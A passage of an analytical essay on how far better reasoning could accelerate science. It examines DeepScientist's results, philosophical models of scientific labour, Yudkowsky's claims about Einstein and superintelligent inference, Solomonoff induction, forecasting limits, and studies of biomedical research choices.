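Suppose a scientist has ten approaches to a problem, and each has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. A perfect planner who knows only these chances will still fail on the first attempt 90% of the time. If it keeps going until something works or it runs out of approaches, it makes 6.5 attempts on average, and there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. As with the chemist's ten compounds, nobody could do better without further evidence.

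Now suppose the 10% is only an average, and a closer look at the evidence would show that five of the approaches have an 18% chance of success and five have a 2% chance. A planner who can tell them apart tries the better five first. Those attempts still fail 82% of the time, which is only slightly better than 90%, but they succeed 1.8 times as often. When most attempts fail, a slightly lower failure rate can mean a large speedup, so the failure rate alone doesn't show how much of the failure was avoidable.

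DeepScientist offers a rough test of how much judgment helps. A language model scored each idea before the system chose which ones to test, and about 1.9% of the chosen ideas worked. Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three problems, and the success rate was effectively zero. If random ideas were as good as chosen ones, 300 failures would happen only about 0.3% of the time, so the scoring clearly helped. But 300 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 1%, so the scoring may have only doubled the success rate, or it may have raised it much more.

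Better execution could have helped as much as better judgment. When experts examined 300 failed tests, about 60% had stopped early because of programming errors, so those tests were not evidence about the ideas. Competent programming would have prevented these failures. If the same share of all the failures had this cause, only about 450 of the 1,100 tests were fair, and 4.6% of those succeeded. With flawless programming and ideas of the same quality, the system would have made about 51 advances instead of 21, a 2.4-fold gain. The speedup per hour of computing would be smaller, since a run that crashes early uses less computing time than one that finishes.

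### Why a community may need to be inefficient

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists should divide their labour between rival theories, even if they all agree on which theory is more likely to be right. An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten teams have two theories to choose from, and exactly one is right. Everyone gives the first theory a 60% chance and the second a 40% chance. Each team that works on the right theory has a 50% chance of making the discovery.

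If all ten teams choose the likelier theory, the chance of a discovery is just under 60%. If five teams work on each theory, it is 97%, because five teams working on the right theory will almost always make the discovery. No other split does better. Even a perfect planner would therefore assign five teams to the wrong theory, so half of the effort would unavoidably reach a dead end.

Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that ambition can produce such a split without a planner. If credit for the discovery goes to one of the successful teams at random, teams working on the crowded theory have a reason to switch to one with fewer competitors. In the example, the teams settle at six and four, which gives a 96.6% chance of a discovery, almost as high as with the best possible split.

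In Kevin Zollman's models, scientists can be inefficient because they share results too widely. They choose between options such as treating ulcers with antacids or with antibiotics. They learn correctly from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with, but they always use whichever option currently looks best. If everybody hears everything, a few unlucky results can turn the whole community against the better option, and then nobody tests it again. Communities with fewer connections are slower to agree but more likely to be right. Zollman's historical example is a flawed 1954 study that convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not revive the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s.

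Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested a similar idea on 180 people with training in statistics. They ran eight pairs of competitions. In each pair, two groups worked on the same problem, which was to choose the variables for a model that would predict, for example, a company's weekly sales. In one group, everybody could see the group's four best solutions. In the other, each person saw only the solutions of their four nearest neighbours in a virtual ring. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add a variable, remove one, or copy somebody else's solution.

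The ring groups, whose network was less efficient, did better than the fully connected groups in all eight pairs, and their best solutions were 20% better on average. They found the best possible answer in four of the eight problems, while the fully connected groups never did. The fully connected groups were ahead after the first round, when 64% of their members copied the best available solution, but the copying left most of them searching in the same place. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but the ring groups spread out more and found 36% more distinct solutions.

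This result depends heavily on the experiment's rules. Participants could change only one variable at a time, and the software returned them to their previous solution if the new one was worse, so nobody could accept a worse solution temporarily to reach a better one. In a 2012 experiment with different rules, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that poorly connected groups generally did worse. The sales problem also had only 14 variables and 16,384 possible solutions, so a computer could have tried them all.

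In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), Strevens argues more broadly that science works because of an "iron rule" that scientists must settle their disputes by empirical tests and leave philosophy, religion and beauty out of their official arguments. He considers the rule irrational in a sense, since a good philosophical argument may be relevant. But he thinks that without it, clever people would rather argue than spend years on tedious measurements. In one of his examples, Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally raced to identify a brain hormone, and had to process enormous numbers of animal brains to get a tiny amount of it. If Strevens is right, much of the drudgery that looks like waste produces the details that scientists eventually use to decide between theories.

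### Which of these would an ideal reasoner still need?

Most of these remedies work by correcting some other weakness. Zollman's scientists need slow communication because they never test an option they think is worse. Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures either 60% or 40%. If doctors think there is a 45% chance that the new treatment cures 60%, they expect it to cure 49%, so doctors who think only of the next patient never try it.

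A planner with 1,000 patients to treat would give the new treatment to the first 100. On average, this means one fewer cure among them, but the results will almost always show which figure is right. If the figure is 60%, the new treatment then cures 90 more of the remaining 900 patients. Allowing for the small chance of a misleading result, the planner cures about 38 more patients on average than the short-sighted doctors. The planner gets the benefit of exploration without hiding results. Slow communication is less reliable, because it keeps some doctors using the new treatment only until they hear the bad news.

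In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) make the same point about whole communities. If scientists could coordinate and communicate perfectly, they could assign a few laboratories to the less promising theories and share the results, and nobody would have to be stubborn, biased or badly informed. In other models, a little confirmation bias helps a community, and even distrust between groups can help, but Wu and O'Connor point out that none of these mechanisms produces exactly the right amount of exploration.

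They also describe the drawbacks of diversity. Doctors who keep using a worse treatment harm their patients. Slow communication improves the final answer mostly on hard problems, where good data are already scarce, and it works by keeping useful data from people for a long time. With too much bias or too little contact, a community may never agree. Companies can also exploit disagreement. The tobacco industry paid for research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

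Wu and O'Connor would prefer funding bodies to give most of their money to the leading theories and a smaller amount to the others, perhaps by a weighted lottery when experts disagree. They admit that real science is harder to manage than it is in the models. People disagree about what a result means and which theory it favours, and a laboratory with expensive equipment can't easily switch to a new question.

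The value of mavericks also depends partly on the limits of their colleagues. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) simulated scientists searching for the true explanation among 14 candidates. Scientists who ignored the consensus sped up the discovery, and a mixture of research styles did best overall. But the simulated scientists could not remember their past choices. A reasoner that remembered what it had tried could compare all 14 candidates systematically.

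An ideal reasoner would not need slow communication, stubborn colleagues or a hunger for credit. It also would not need Strevens's rule to make it do tedious work, though someone or something would still have to take measurements whenever the existing evidence could not settle a question. It would still need to divide its effort between rival theories, because it would be uncertain which one is right and because putting more teams on the same theory brings diminishing returns.

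DeepScientist already combines this division of labour with shared results. In a one-week test, each copy worked on a different weakness of an existing method, and all the copies pooled their findings after every five cycles of work. The system made one advance with 4 processors and eleven with 16. Weng and colleagues credit the shared record of successes and failures for the increase, but they did not test the system without sharing. A baseline of one advance in one week is also too small to show how output grows with computing power.

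## How much could be worked out from evidence already in hand?

Someone with better judgment might also learn more from existing results. At the extreme, a good enough reasoner would need few new experiments because the old ones already contained the answer. Yudkowsky argued for something close to this in four short essays, one from September 2007 and three from May 2008.

### Counting evidence in bits

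In 1919 British astronomers photographed a solar eclipse to test general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the result contradicted his theory. He replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky defends this answer by asking how much evidence Einstein must have had to think of the right theory at all.

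One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a hypothesis. Raising one of N equally likely hypotheses to even odds takes about log₂ N bits, which is 20 bits for a million hypotheses and 27 for a hundred million. Weaker evidence leaves too many candidates. For example, if each false hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test, about a hundred false ones out of a hundred million will pass along with the true one.

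*Faster Than Science* applies this to all the equations that someone could specify in 32 bits, of which there are about 4.3 billion. If they all start out equally likely, the evidence needed to establish one of them divides up as follows:

| Change in the probability of one equation | Odds multiply by | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 4.3 billion to 10% | 477 million | 28.8 |
| From 10% to 90% | 81 | 6.3 |
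| From 90% to 99.9% | 111 | 6.8 |

A scientist who is right to give a new theory a 10% chance already has 82% of the evidence needed to reach 90%. Yudkowsky concludes that there is often a period when a scientist rationally knows something that no experiment has confirmed. The scientific method has rules for testing ideas but none for finding them, even though finding the right idea takes most of the evidence when there are many possible explanations.

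The arithmetic is right, but bits do not measure effort. A single measurement accurate to one part in a million can supply up to 20 bits, as much as twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no experiments. The last few bits can also take the most effort to obtain. For example, a drug that enters phase 3 already has a better than even chance of passing, yet phase 3 trials are the largest.

Hanson also objected, in a comment on the essay, that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein could just have been lucky. If the evidence has narrowed a question to a thousand candidates, and a thousand theorists each pick one at random and believe in it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is right, although none had grounds for more than 0.1% confidence. A theorist who was right would have got about ten bits of the information needed to identify the theory from luck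 rather than evidence.

Luck is very unlikely to have supplied all 32 bits, since a thousand random guesses among 4.3 billion equations would have only about a one in four million chance of including the right one. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Einstein's Speed* and adds that Einstein was right several times in a row. He also warns that people remember the scientists who found the right answer first, on the least evidence, which makes reasoning this way look safer than it is.

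Yudkowsky also argues, less convincingly, that Einstein probably had enough evidence to be nearly certain of the right theory, because it is unlikely that he had just enough to notice it. But evidence often builds up gradually while many people look for a theory, so the first person to propose the right one may have barely enough evidence to notice it.

### The formal ideal

The usual mathematical standard for how well anyone could learn from data is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, developed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Programs that new observations contradict are dropped. The rest predict what comes next, each counting in proportion to its weight, so the shortest remaining programs have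 the most influence.

Suppose that the observations are a string of ones and zeros, and that some process μ, which may involve chance, produces them. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the probabilities for μ. At step t, let p be the true probability that the next digit is a one and q the probability that Solomonoff induction gives. Then

expected total of (q − p)² over all steps ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K ≈ 0.35K

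The total stays below this limit however long the string is, because the true process is among the candidates and has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ. The method therefore always gives the whole string at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. Bad predictions lower this ratio on average, so the limit on the ratio also limits the total error. If K is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347, and the expected number of predictions that are wrong by half or more is at most 1,386, even over an endless string.

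This is a strong guarantee for a method that starts with no knowledge of the world. But Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, because no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever produce the next digit. Even when the evidence is sufficient and a search is possible in principle, the search may take too long. For example, two short blocks of text and their encrypted versions are usually enough to single out a 128-bit key, but trying every key at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years.

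The guarantee also covers only predictions, not explanations. If two theories predict exactly the same observations, data never change the odds between them, so the ideal reasoner keeps the odds it started with, which depend on the theories' lengths. Those lengths depend somewhat on the programming language used to write the theories. The choice of language makes little difference to the reasoner's predictions after enough data, but it can make a large difference after only a few observations.

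### Three frames of a falling apple

The boldest claim in the four essays is in *That Alien Message*, where Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall on a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. He claims only that it would be directly considering the theory, not that it would prefer it to Newton's theory of gravity. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

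Most of the essay is a story about a world full of Einsteins that receives pictures from another universe, one every ten years. The people there infer much of that universe's physics from very few pictures, but even they need new data. After ten years studying the first picture, they have two leading theories. The second picture refutes one, and the third forces a major change to the other.

The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023. He agrees that a superintelligence could learn a lot from a few frames of a falling apple. If the apple turns slightly, for example, the shift in its markings would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. But further frames soon add very little, because the twenty-first is largely predictable from the first twenty.

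The frames also don't show that masses attract one another. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect his argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance, and a housing to keep out draughts.

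The webcam shows two apples falling side by side without visibly attracting each other. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

Three frames give even less information than titotal allows. Any three positions fit a curve of constant acceleration exactly, so three frames give a value for the apple's acceleration, but checking that it is constant takes a fourth. General relativity's predictions for an apple near the ground differ from Newton's by at most about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam could detect. The ideal reasoner would therefore keep its starting preference between the two theories. If general relativity takes 50 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, it would start out about a million billion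 times less likely and remain so.

Yudkowsky's defenders argue against that starting preference, saying that Newton's theory seems simpler to people who learned it first, but Einstein's equations are also short for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. This is a fair point about someone who knows what Einstein knew, because electromagnetism and the constant speed of light had already made Newton's picture of space and time untenable. But someone with only three frames of an apple wouldn't know about either of these.

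Other defenders suggest that shadows and water drops in the picture reveal something about light, and that the laws of light lead to relativity. But an ordinary webcam records only three broad bands of colour, which is too coarse to recover a spectrum. They also point out that a few frames contain millions of bits, whereas the laws of physics might fit into a few thousand. However, a program that reproduces the frames using those laws must also describe the camera, the lighting and the apple. A crude rule for moving a red patch down a screen may well be shorter than that program.

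titotal's best argument is a trick. He shows his readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, asks them to think how a superintelligence might derive relativity from the two, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. Neither program contained relativity or even Newtonian gravity. A reasoner that confidently inferred either theory from such pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

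Yudkowsky's claim is almost certainly false if he means that the frames would give a superintelligence good reason to take relativity seriously. He may well be right if he means only that the theory would be somewhere on its list, but a mind with enough computing power could list every theory of that length before seeing any frames. This leaves open how much an AI could learn from existing evidence in practice, since, as titotal accepts, no real system would be restricted to two or three pictures.

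### What Einstein had to go on

Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* presents general relativity as an achievement of reasoning from very little data. It says that Einstein studied the character of the known laws of physics and inferred what a law of gravity ought to look like. As far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used the orbit of Mercury only at the end, to check the answer. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds (43/3600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory can explain. Yudkowsky writes that Einstein made no mistakes that took further experimental evidence to correct.

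Historians describe a much messier process, in which Einstein took eight years to reach general relativity. According to Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, perhaps the most important observation was an old one, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Einstein also had special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time, which rested on a century of experiments with electricity and magnetism. Norton argues that Einstein's famous principles could not have led him to general relativity by themselves. Einstein relied just as much on mundane requirements, such as conserving energy and momentum and agreeing with Newton's theory where gravity is weak.

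Einstein came close to the field equations of general relativity three years early. In *Arch and scaffold*, Janssen and Renn (2015) describe a notebook from 1912 and 1913 in which he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered the equations that Einstein published on 4 November 1915, three weeks before the final version. The two men rejected these equations because of problems with the physical interpretation, and in June 1913 they published different ones that were wrong.

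That summer Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used the new equations to calculate Mercury's orbit, a episode Weinstein (2022) reconstructs in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because their value for the Sun's mass was ten times too large and the effect grows with the square of the mass. The corrected figure was 18, less than half of what they needed. Einstein kept quiet about the result and carried on with the theory. When the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita raised objections in the spring of 1915, Einstein replied that he had become even more firmly convinced the theory was right.

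Einstein changed his mind about his 1913 equations in the autumn of 1915. In September he found that they failed a test involving rotation, which they had seemed to pass in 1913 only because he had made algebra mistakes. In October he found that his proof that no other equations would work was also faulty. He went back to the equations from the notebook, and on 18 November he obtained the correct 43 arcseconds for Mercury. *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I* (2012) quotes a letter in which he lists the 18 arcseconds given by the old equations among their problems.

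So Yudkowsky is wrong about Mercury, which Einstein used from 1913 onwards. But this history still supports his broader argument, because Einstein found his errors by redoing calculations, and these accounts mention no new observation that forced him to. A reasoner that made no mistakes in algebra and understood its own equations might have saved most of the three years after the notebook. Saving all three would have cut the calendar time from eight years to five, a speedup of 1.6 times. A better reasoner might also have shortened the other five.

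Einstein had been just as sure of the wrong theory only months before he completed the right one, so his certainty was weak evidence that he had reasoned correctly.

Philosophers have long puzzled over how Mercury's orbit could support the theory when astronomers already knew about the orbit. One answer is that Einstein learned in November 1915 what his equations implied, though he learned nothing new about Mercury. An ideal reasoner would have known the implications as soon as it wrote the equations down. The match was also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Astronomers then put the unexplained motion at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. If a wrong theory was equally likely to give any value from 0 to 100, it had about a 10% chance of matching, so the match supplied about three bits of evidence. As Yudkowsky says, most of the evidence for the theory must have come from elsewhere.

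### The eclipse of 1919

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to Einstein in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they write that general relativity went eight years without a test on new data, and that this held up no real scientific progress because Mercury's orbit had already shown that the theory was right. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

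The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. He completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse test. Theorists made progress in the meantime, as the supplement implies. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, mention that Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of the equations in January 1916.

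The earlier years of waiting may have been a greater loss. Astronomers tried to measure the bending of starlight at eclipses in 1912, 1914 and 1918 but published no results. The *Introduction to Volume 7* of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein recounts that Erwin Freundlich took an expedition to the Crimea in August 1914, but war broke out, and Russian authorities imprisoned the scientists and confiscated their instruments. Clouds blocked an American team's view near Kiev.

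Discover's *How the 1919 Solar Eclipse Made Einstein the World's Most Famous Scientist* suggests that these failures were lucky for Einstein, because his prediction was still wrong. His 1914 theory gave a deflection of 0.83 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, and the true figure is about 1.75. The failures may have set physics back, since a good photograph could have exposed the error about a year before he found it himself. In principle he could have found it without a photograph, but in practice the experiment might have been faster.

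*Einstein's Speed* dismisses the 1919 eclipse measurement as too imprecise and says it favoured relativity "essentially by luck". That was a common view after 1980, when the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the astronomers had discarded a valid set of photographs that did not fit Einstein's prediction. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed the data and concluded that the original analysis was sound and the 1980 reanalysis was not. Daniel Kennefick, in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), accepts that the eclipse was not a very stringent test but finds that it gave good grounds for preferring Einstein's theory to Newton's.

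### Known facts that nobody connects

Einstein was exceptional, but a case from medicine suggests that ordinary evidence also goes unused. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other showed that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help them. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had the disorder on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease.

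Swanson made his suggestion entirely by reading. He called such links "undiscovered public knowledge" and later found a similar one between magnesium and migraine. But he could not have known from the papers alone that fish oil would work, or that it would help only one of the two groups of patients.

Rodriguez-Esteban (2022), in *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research*, looked for this pattern on a large scale, using a database of published relations between genes, diseases and chemicals. In one example, a paper reported that the solvent isopropanol increases the activity of a certain gene, and another linked that gene to kidney disease. A third paper connected isopropanol with kidney disease in January 2013, about a year and a half after the second of these facts appeared.

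The database contained 6,261,706 pairs of facts that shared an element in this way. Within five years, only 0.25% of them had led to a paper that connected the two outer elements. In a second dataset of 17 million pairs, the rate was 0.26%. The rate was 0.47% when the two original papers were two links apart in the citation network, and 0.18% when they were five links apart.

Most pairs probably lead nowhere, so the other 99.75% are not all missed discoveries. Many of the pairs that somebody tested may also have given negative results that nobody published. The order of the papers doesn't prove that anyone used the first two facts to find the third, either. The effect of distance is better evidence of missed opportunities. If all pairs led to discoveries as often as those two links apart, there would be nearly twice as many discoveries (0.47% of pairs compared with 0.25%). Even that estimate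 is probably too high, since papers close together in the network tend to be about more closely related subjects.

A reasoner that had read everything would not be hindered by the distance, but it would still have to decide which of six million pairs to investigate. Swanson warned of this problem, which arises because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of papers.

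Some papers also go almost unread for decades, as Mendel's did. In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues searched more than 22 million papers for those known as "sleeping beauties", which attract few citations for many years and then suddenly attract many. One of the most extreme was a 1958 paper on how to make graphite oxide. It became popular only about fifty years later, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists realised that graphite oxide was a convenient starting point for making it. Another was Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on simplifying data with many variables, using a method that is laborious by hand but easy on a computer.

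Both delays seem to have had causes beyond a failure to read the papers. Chemists in 1958 had little reason to want graphene, and statisticians in 1901 had no computers. An ideal reasoner might have seen the possibilities earlier, but it would have needed other discoveries or tools to make use of them. Citations also measure attention rather than understanding, so a paper that was rarely cited for years may still have had a few readers who knew its value. Mathematics offers the most scope for speedup from reasoning alone, since a proof needs no new observations. AI programs have recently found short proofs that people had missed.

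### Systems that nobody can predict

For some questions, no amount of thought about existing data will replace waiting to see what happens. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, the forecast remains useful for about

T = d · log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Halving the error in the starting measurements therefore extends the forecast by only one doubling time. If errors double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by five days.

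Weather behaves roughly like this, or somewhat worse, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that daily weather outside the tropics can be usefully forecast about ten days ahead. They found that reducing the initial errors tenfold would add at most five days, and that a limit would probably remain even with nearly perfect models and measurements. If so, human forecasters have already reached about two-thirds of that limit.

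Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discusses such limits in a 2017 article, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He accepts that they are real but argues that people may still be far from reaching them in many fields. His evidence includes the political forecasting tournament that the Good Judgement Project entered. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the project, reported that its best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

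A gap that large between people with access to the same news shows that most forecasters were well short of the limit, though it can't show where the limit lies. The gap may also be weak evidence about laboratory science. Researchers rarely need to predict the exact path of a chaotic system, and can often learn its laws or average behaviour without doing so. The limit matters more when they want to replace an experiment with a calculation, for example to predict how a new drug will affect a particular patient. In that example, the missing information may be the state of the patient's body, which no existing paper contains.

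## How many experiments could better choices save?

When existing evidence can't settle a question, someone has to run experiments, but a good reasoner might need far fewer of them. If an experiment can only come out yes or no, and the remaining explanations are equally likely, the most informative experiment is one where half of the explanations predict yes and half predict no.

### Halving the possibilities

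Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 hypotheses is true. A test that splits them evenly leaves 512 whichever way it comes out, the next leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. A scientist who tests the hypotheses one at a time needs about 512 tests on average, so halving gives an effort speedup of about 51. (It need not give any calendar speedup. A laboratory with enough benches could test all 1,024 at once and finish just as soon.)

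| What each test does | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| Splits the remaining hypotheses evenly | 10 |
| Splits all the hypotheses at random, about half and half | 11.3 |
| Separates a tenth of the remaining hypotheses from the rest | about 21 |
| Checks a single hypothesis | about 512 |

The scientist in the second row picks tests without looking at which hypotheses remain, but every available test divides the hypotheses roughly in half. This scientist does almost as well as the perfect planner, so careful choice saves a lot only when most of the available experiments are uninformative.

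Whether an even split is possible depends on the laboratory as well as the reasoner. The chemist who needed an average of 5.5 tests to find the one active compound among ten could test only one compound at a time. If the chemist can mix several compounds in one tube without them interfering with one another, the average can fall to 3.4.

Some searches also give graded results, which help much more than a plain no. *Chemical space exploration* considers a search for one molecule among an astronomical number of possibilities. A chemist could reach the target from any starting molecule in about 100 steps, changing one atom or bond at a time. A perfect search would therefore need to examine only hundreds of molecules, if each step towards the target improves the score. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates so far, needs to examine between 100 and several million,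 depending on the target and on how smoothly the score changes.

### Noise, cost and missing hypotheses

Real experiments sometimes give the wrong answer. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, a test that splits the hypotheses evenly provides only 0.53 bits of evidence, and an ideal planner needs about 19 tests instead of 10. A cruder planner that ran each of the ten tests three times and went with the majority would use 30 tests and still have a 25% chance of ending at the wrong hypothesis. Errors are an even bigger problem when testing one hypothesis at a time, since a single pass through all 1,024 would give about 100 false positives.

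When experiments differ in price, the planner should compare how much evidence each one provides per pound. Suppose a test that splits the hypotheses evenly costs £1,000, and one that separates only a tenth of them from the rest costs £100. Finding the answer would cost £10,000 with the even tests and about £2,100 with the lopsided ones.

A more serious problem arises when the true hypothesis is not among those being tested. Ten yes-or-no tests can produce 1,024 patterns of results, and in the halving example each pattern fits exactly one hypothesis, so one hypothesis survives even if all of them are false. Someone who tested the hypotheses one at a time would eventually refute all 1,024 and know that something was missing, but the efficient planner needs extra tests to discover this. If a false survivor has a 50% chance of passing each extra test, five of them will refute it 97% of the time.

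In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue that most AI systems for science have this weakness, because people choose the variables and the goal before the search begins. "A fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits," they write. One warning sign is that every explanation needs an exception under the same conditions. A new way of describing the problem may then help more than another explanation.

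Careful choice helps in simulations where the list of hypotheses is complete. Matiasz, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*, studied how to work out which variables in a biological system affect which others. Without feedback loops, three variables allow 25 diagrams of causes and effects, and seven allow more than a billion. Their program chooses the experiment that would best distinguish between the diagrams that still fit the evidence, and it found the causal structure in fewer experiments than random choice did. It can also identify experiments that would be wasted because they could not add anything to what earlier results already imply. But each experiment covered only two variables, and under that restriction, often no number of experiments can single out the true diagram.

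### What biologists choose to study

The largest study of scientists' own choices is *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), by Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues. According to Nautilus, they used more than two million biomedical papers and almost 300,000 patents from a 30-year period, covering more than 30,000 molecules. They treated each molecule as a point in a network and linked two molecules whenever the same document mentioned both. In this model, science is a sequence of experiments that gradually uncovers the links.

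The team described a research strategy by how strongly scientists prefer well-studied molecules and by the distance in the network between the two molecules they try to connect. They inferred biologists' actual strategy from the order in which the links appeared. Biologists were conservative, mostly exploring the neighbourhood of central, important molecules, and they became more conservative as their fields grew.

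The team then used a supercomputer to try thousands of other strategies on the same network. Philip Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that the team measured efficiency by the number of experiments needed to find a given share of the links known today. Under the more efficient strategies, researchers would take more risks and try more distant connections as the field matured, which is the opposite of what biologists had done. Publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery further.

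Caution works well in a new field. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) quotes Rzhetsky's explanation that many experiments there have a good chance of revealing a link. Caution becomes wasteful once scientists have found most of the links near the centre.

The possible gain depends on how mature the field is and how much of the network people want to uncover. In a second paper, three of the same researchers found that scientists were six times as likely to study a known link as to report a new one, a ratio that stayed stable for 25 years. About one study in seven therefore reported a new link. If every study did, scientists would find new links about seven times as fast, which is a rough ceiling on the gain, but nobody would check the results. If scientists replicated each new link once, they would find new links about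 3.5 times as fast as they do now. Both figures assume that the extra links are as easy to find as the present ones, but Rzhetsky's team expects bolder experiments to fail more often.

The model also counts every link equally, so it measures new facts rather than key insights. A link between two obscure molecules scores as much as one that explains how a common cancer grows. Biologists may return to the same molecules because they matter in many diseases.

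Hindsight biases the comparison in two opposite directions. The team found the best strategy by testing candidates on a network that biologists had already uncovered, which nobody had at the start, so the winning strategy looks better than it should. However, links that nobody has reported count as nonexistent, even if they exist in nature. The comparison therefore leaves out any such links that a bold strategy would have found, and may understate how well bold strategies could do.

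A planner thirty years ago could not have known the best settings, but a sensible one could have followed the general advice to search more widely as the nearby links run out, because that advice doesn't depend on knowing the answers.

Bold research is risky for the scientists who do it, which helps explain why so few choose it. Papers that reported new links had more citations on average, but their success varied more. Winners of the Nobel and other major prizes reported new molecules and new links much more often than their colleagues. The researchers concluded that these rewards were still too small to make up for the risk of failure. A young scientist who needs to publish regularly may therefore be sensible to avoid bold research, even if the field would benefit from more risk-taking.

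### Familiar genes and proteins

Biologists also concentrate on a small share of human genes. In 2018 Thomas Stoeger and colleagues showed that they could largely predict how many papers would be published about a gene from a few of its chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what is known about related genes in laboratory animals. Drug companies similarly concentrate on a small share of proteins. Medical Xpress reported in 2016 that licensed drugs acted on only 667 of about 20,000 human proteins, and that up to 70% of targeted drugs acted on four families of proteins.

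Some of this concentration is reasonable. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) followed three decades of discoveries about how the genes and proteins of baker's yeast interact. Researchers tended to study the important genes and proteins earlier, as an ideal reasoner would, but they also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation.

*The clinical trials puzzle* (Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási, 2023) estimates that testing every druggable protein, meaning every protein that a drug could plausibly act on, will take 170 years if current patterns continue. The paper analysed records of 356,403 clinical trials. More than 96% of the trials focused on proteins that earlier trials had tested, and only about 22% of the 10,648 druggable proteins had been in any trial.

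The 170-year estimate is a fragile extrapolation from recent trends. Vasan and colleagues expected trials to have covered 2,477 proteins by 2025, leaving 8,171. Covering those in 170 years implies about 48 new proteins a year. But their paper gives inconsistent figures for the decade to 2020, with a total of 662 new targets (about 66 a year) and an average of 24 a year. At 66 a year the remaining proteins would take about 120 years, and at 24 a year about 340.

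There is also little reason to test every druggable protein. Some may not play a useful role in any disease, and others may lack a good animal model or a workable molecule. The count also includes proteins that a drug affects incidentally. Four proteins that break down or transport drugs appear in 66% of the trials, though probably few of those trials aimed to treat a disease by acting on them. Vasan and colleagues report that their main results hold when they count only the intended targets.

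They also simulated other ways of choosing targets. In the simulation closest to current practice, companies return to an already tested protein 95% of the time and test 1,121 proteins. If they return only 5% of the time, and otherwise usually try neighbours of tested proteins, they test 4,055, or 3.6 times as many. This result nearly follows from the setup, since companies that repeat fewer targets will cover more. The simulation doesn't show how many of the additional targets would lead to a working drug. Since most drugs that reach phase 2 fail there, a large increase in targets could bring a much smaller increase in medicines.

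### Why good data can narrow the search

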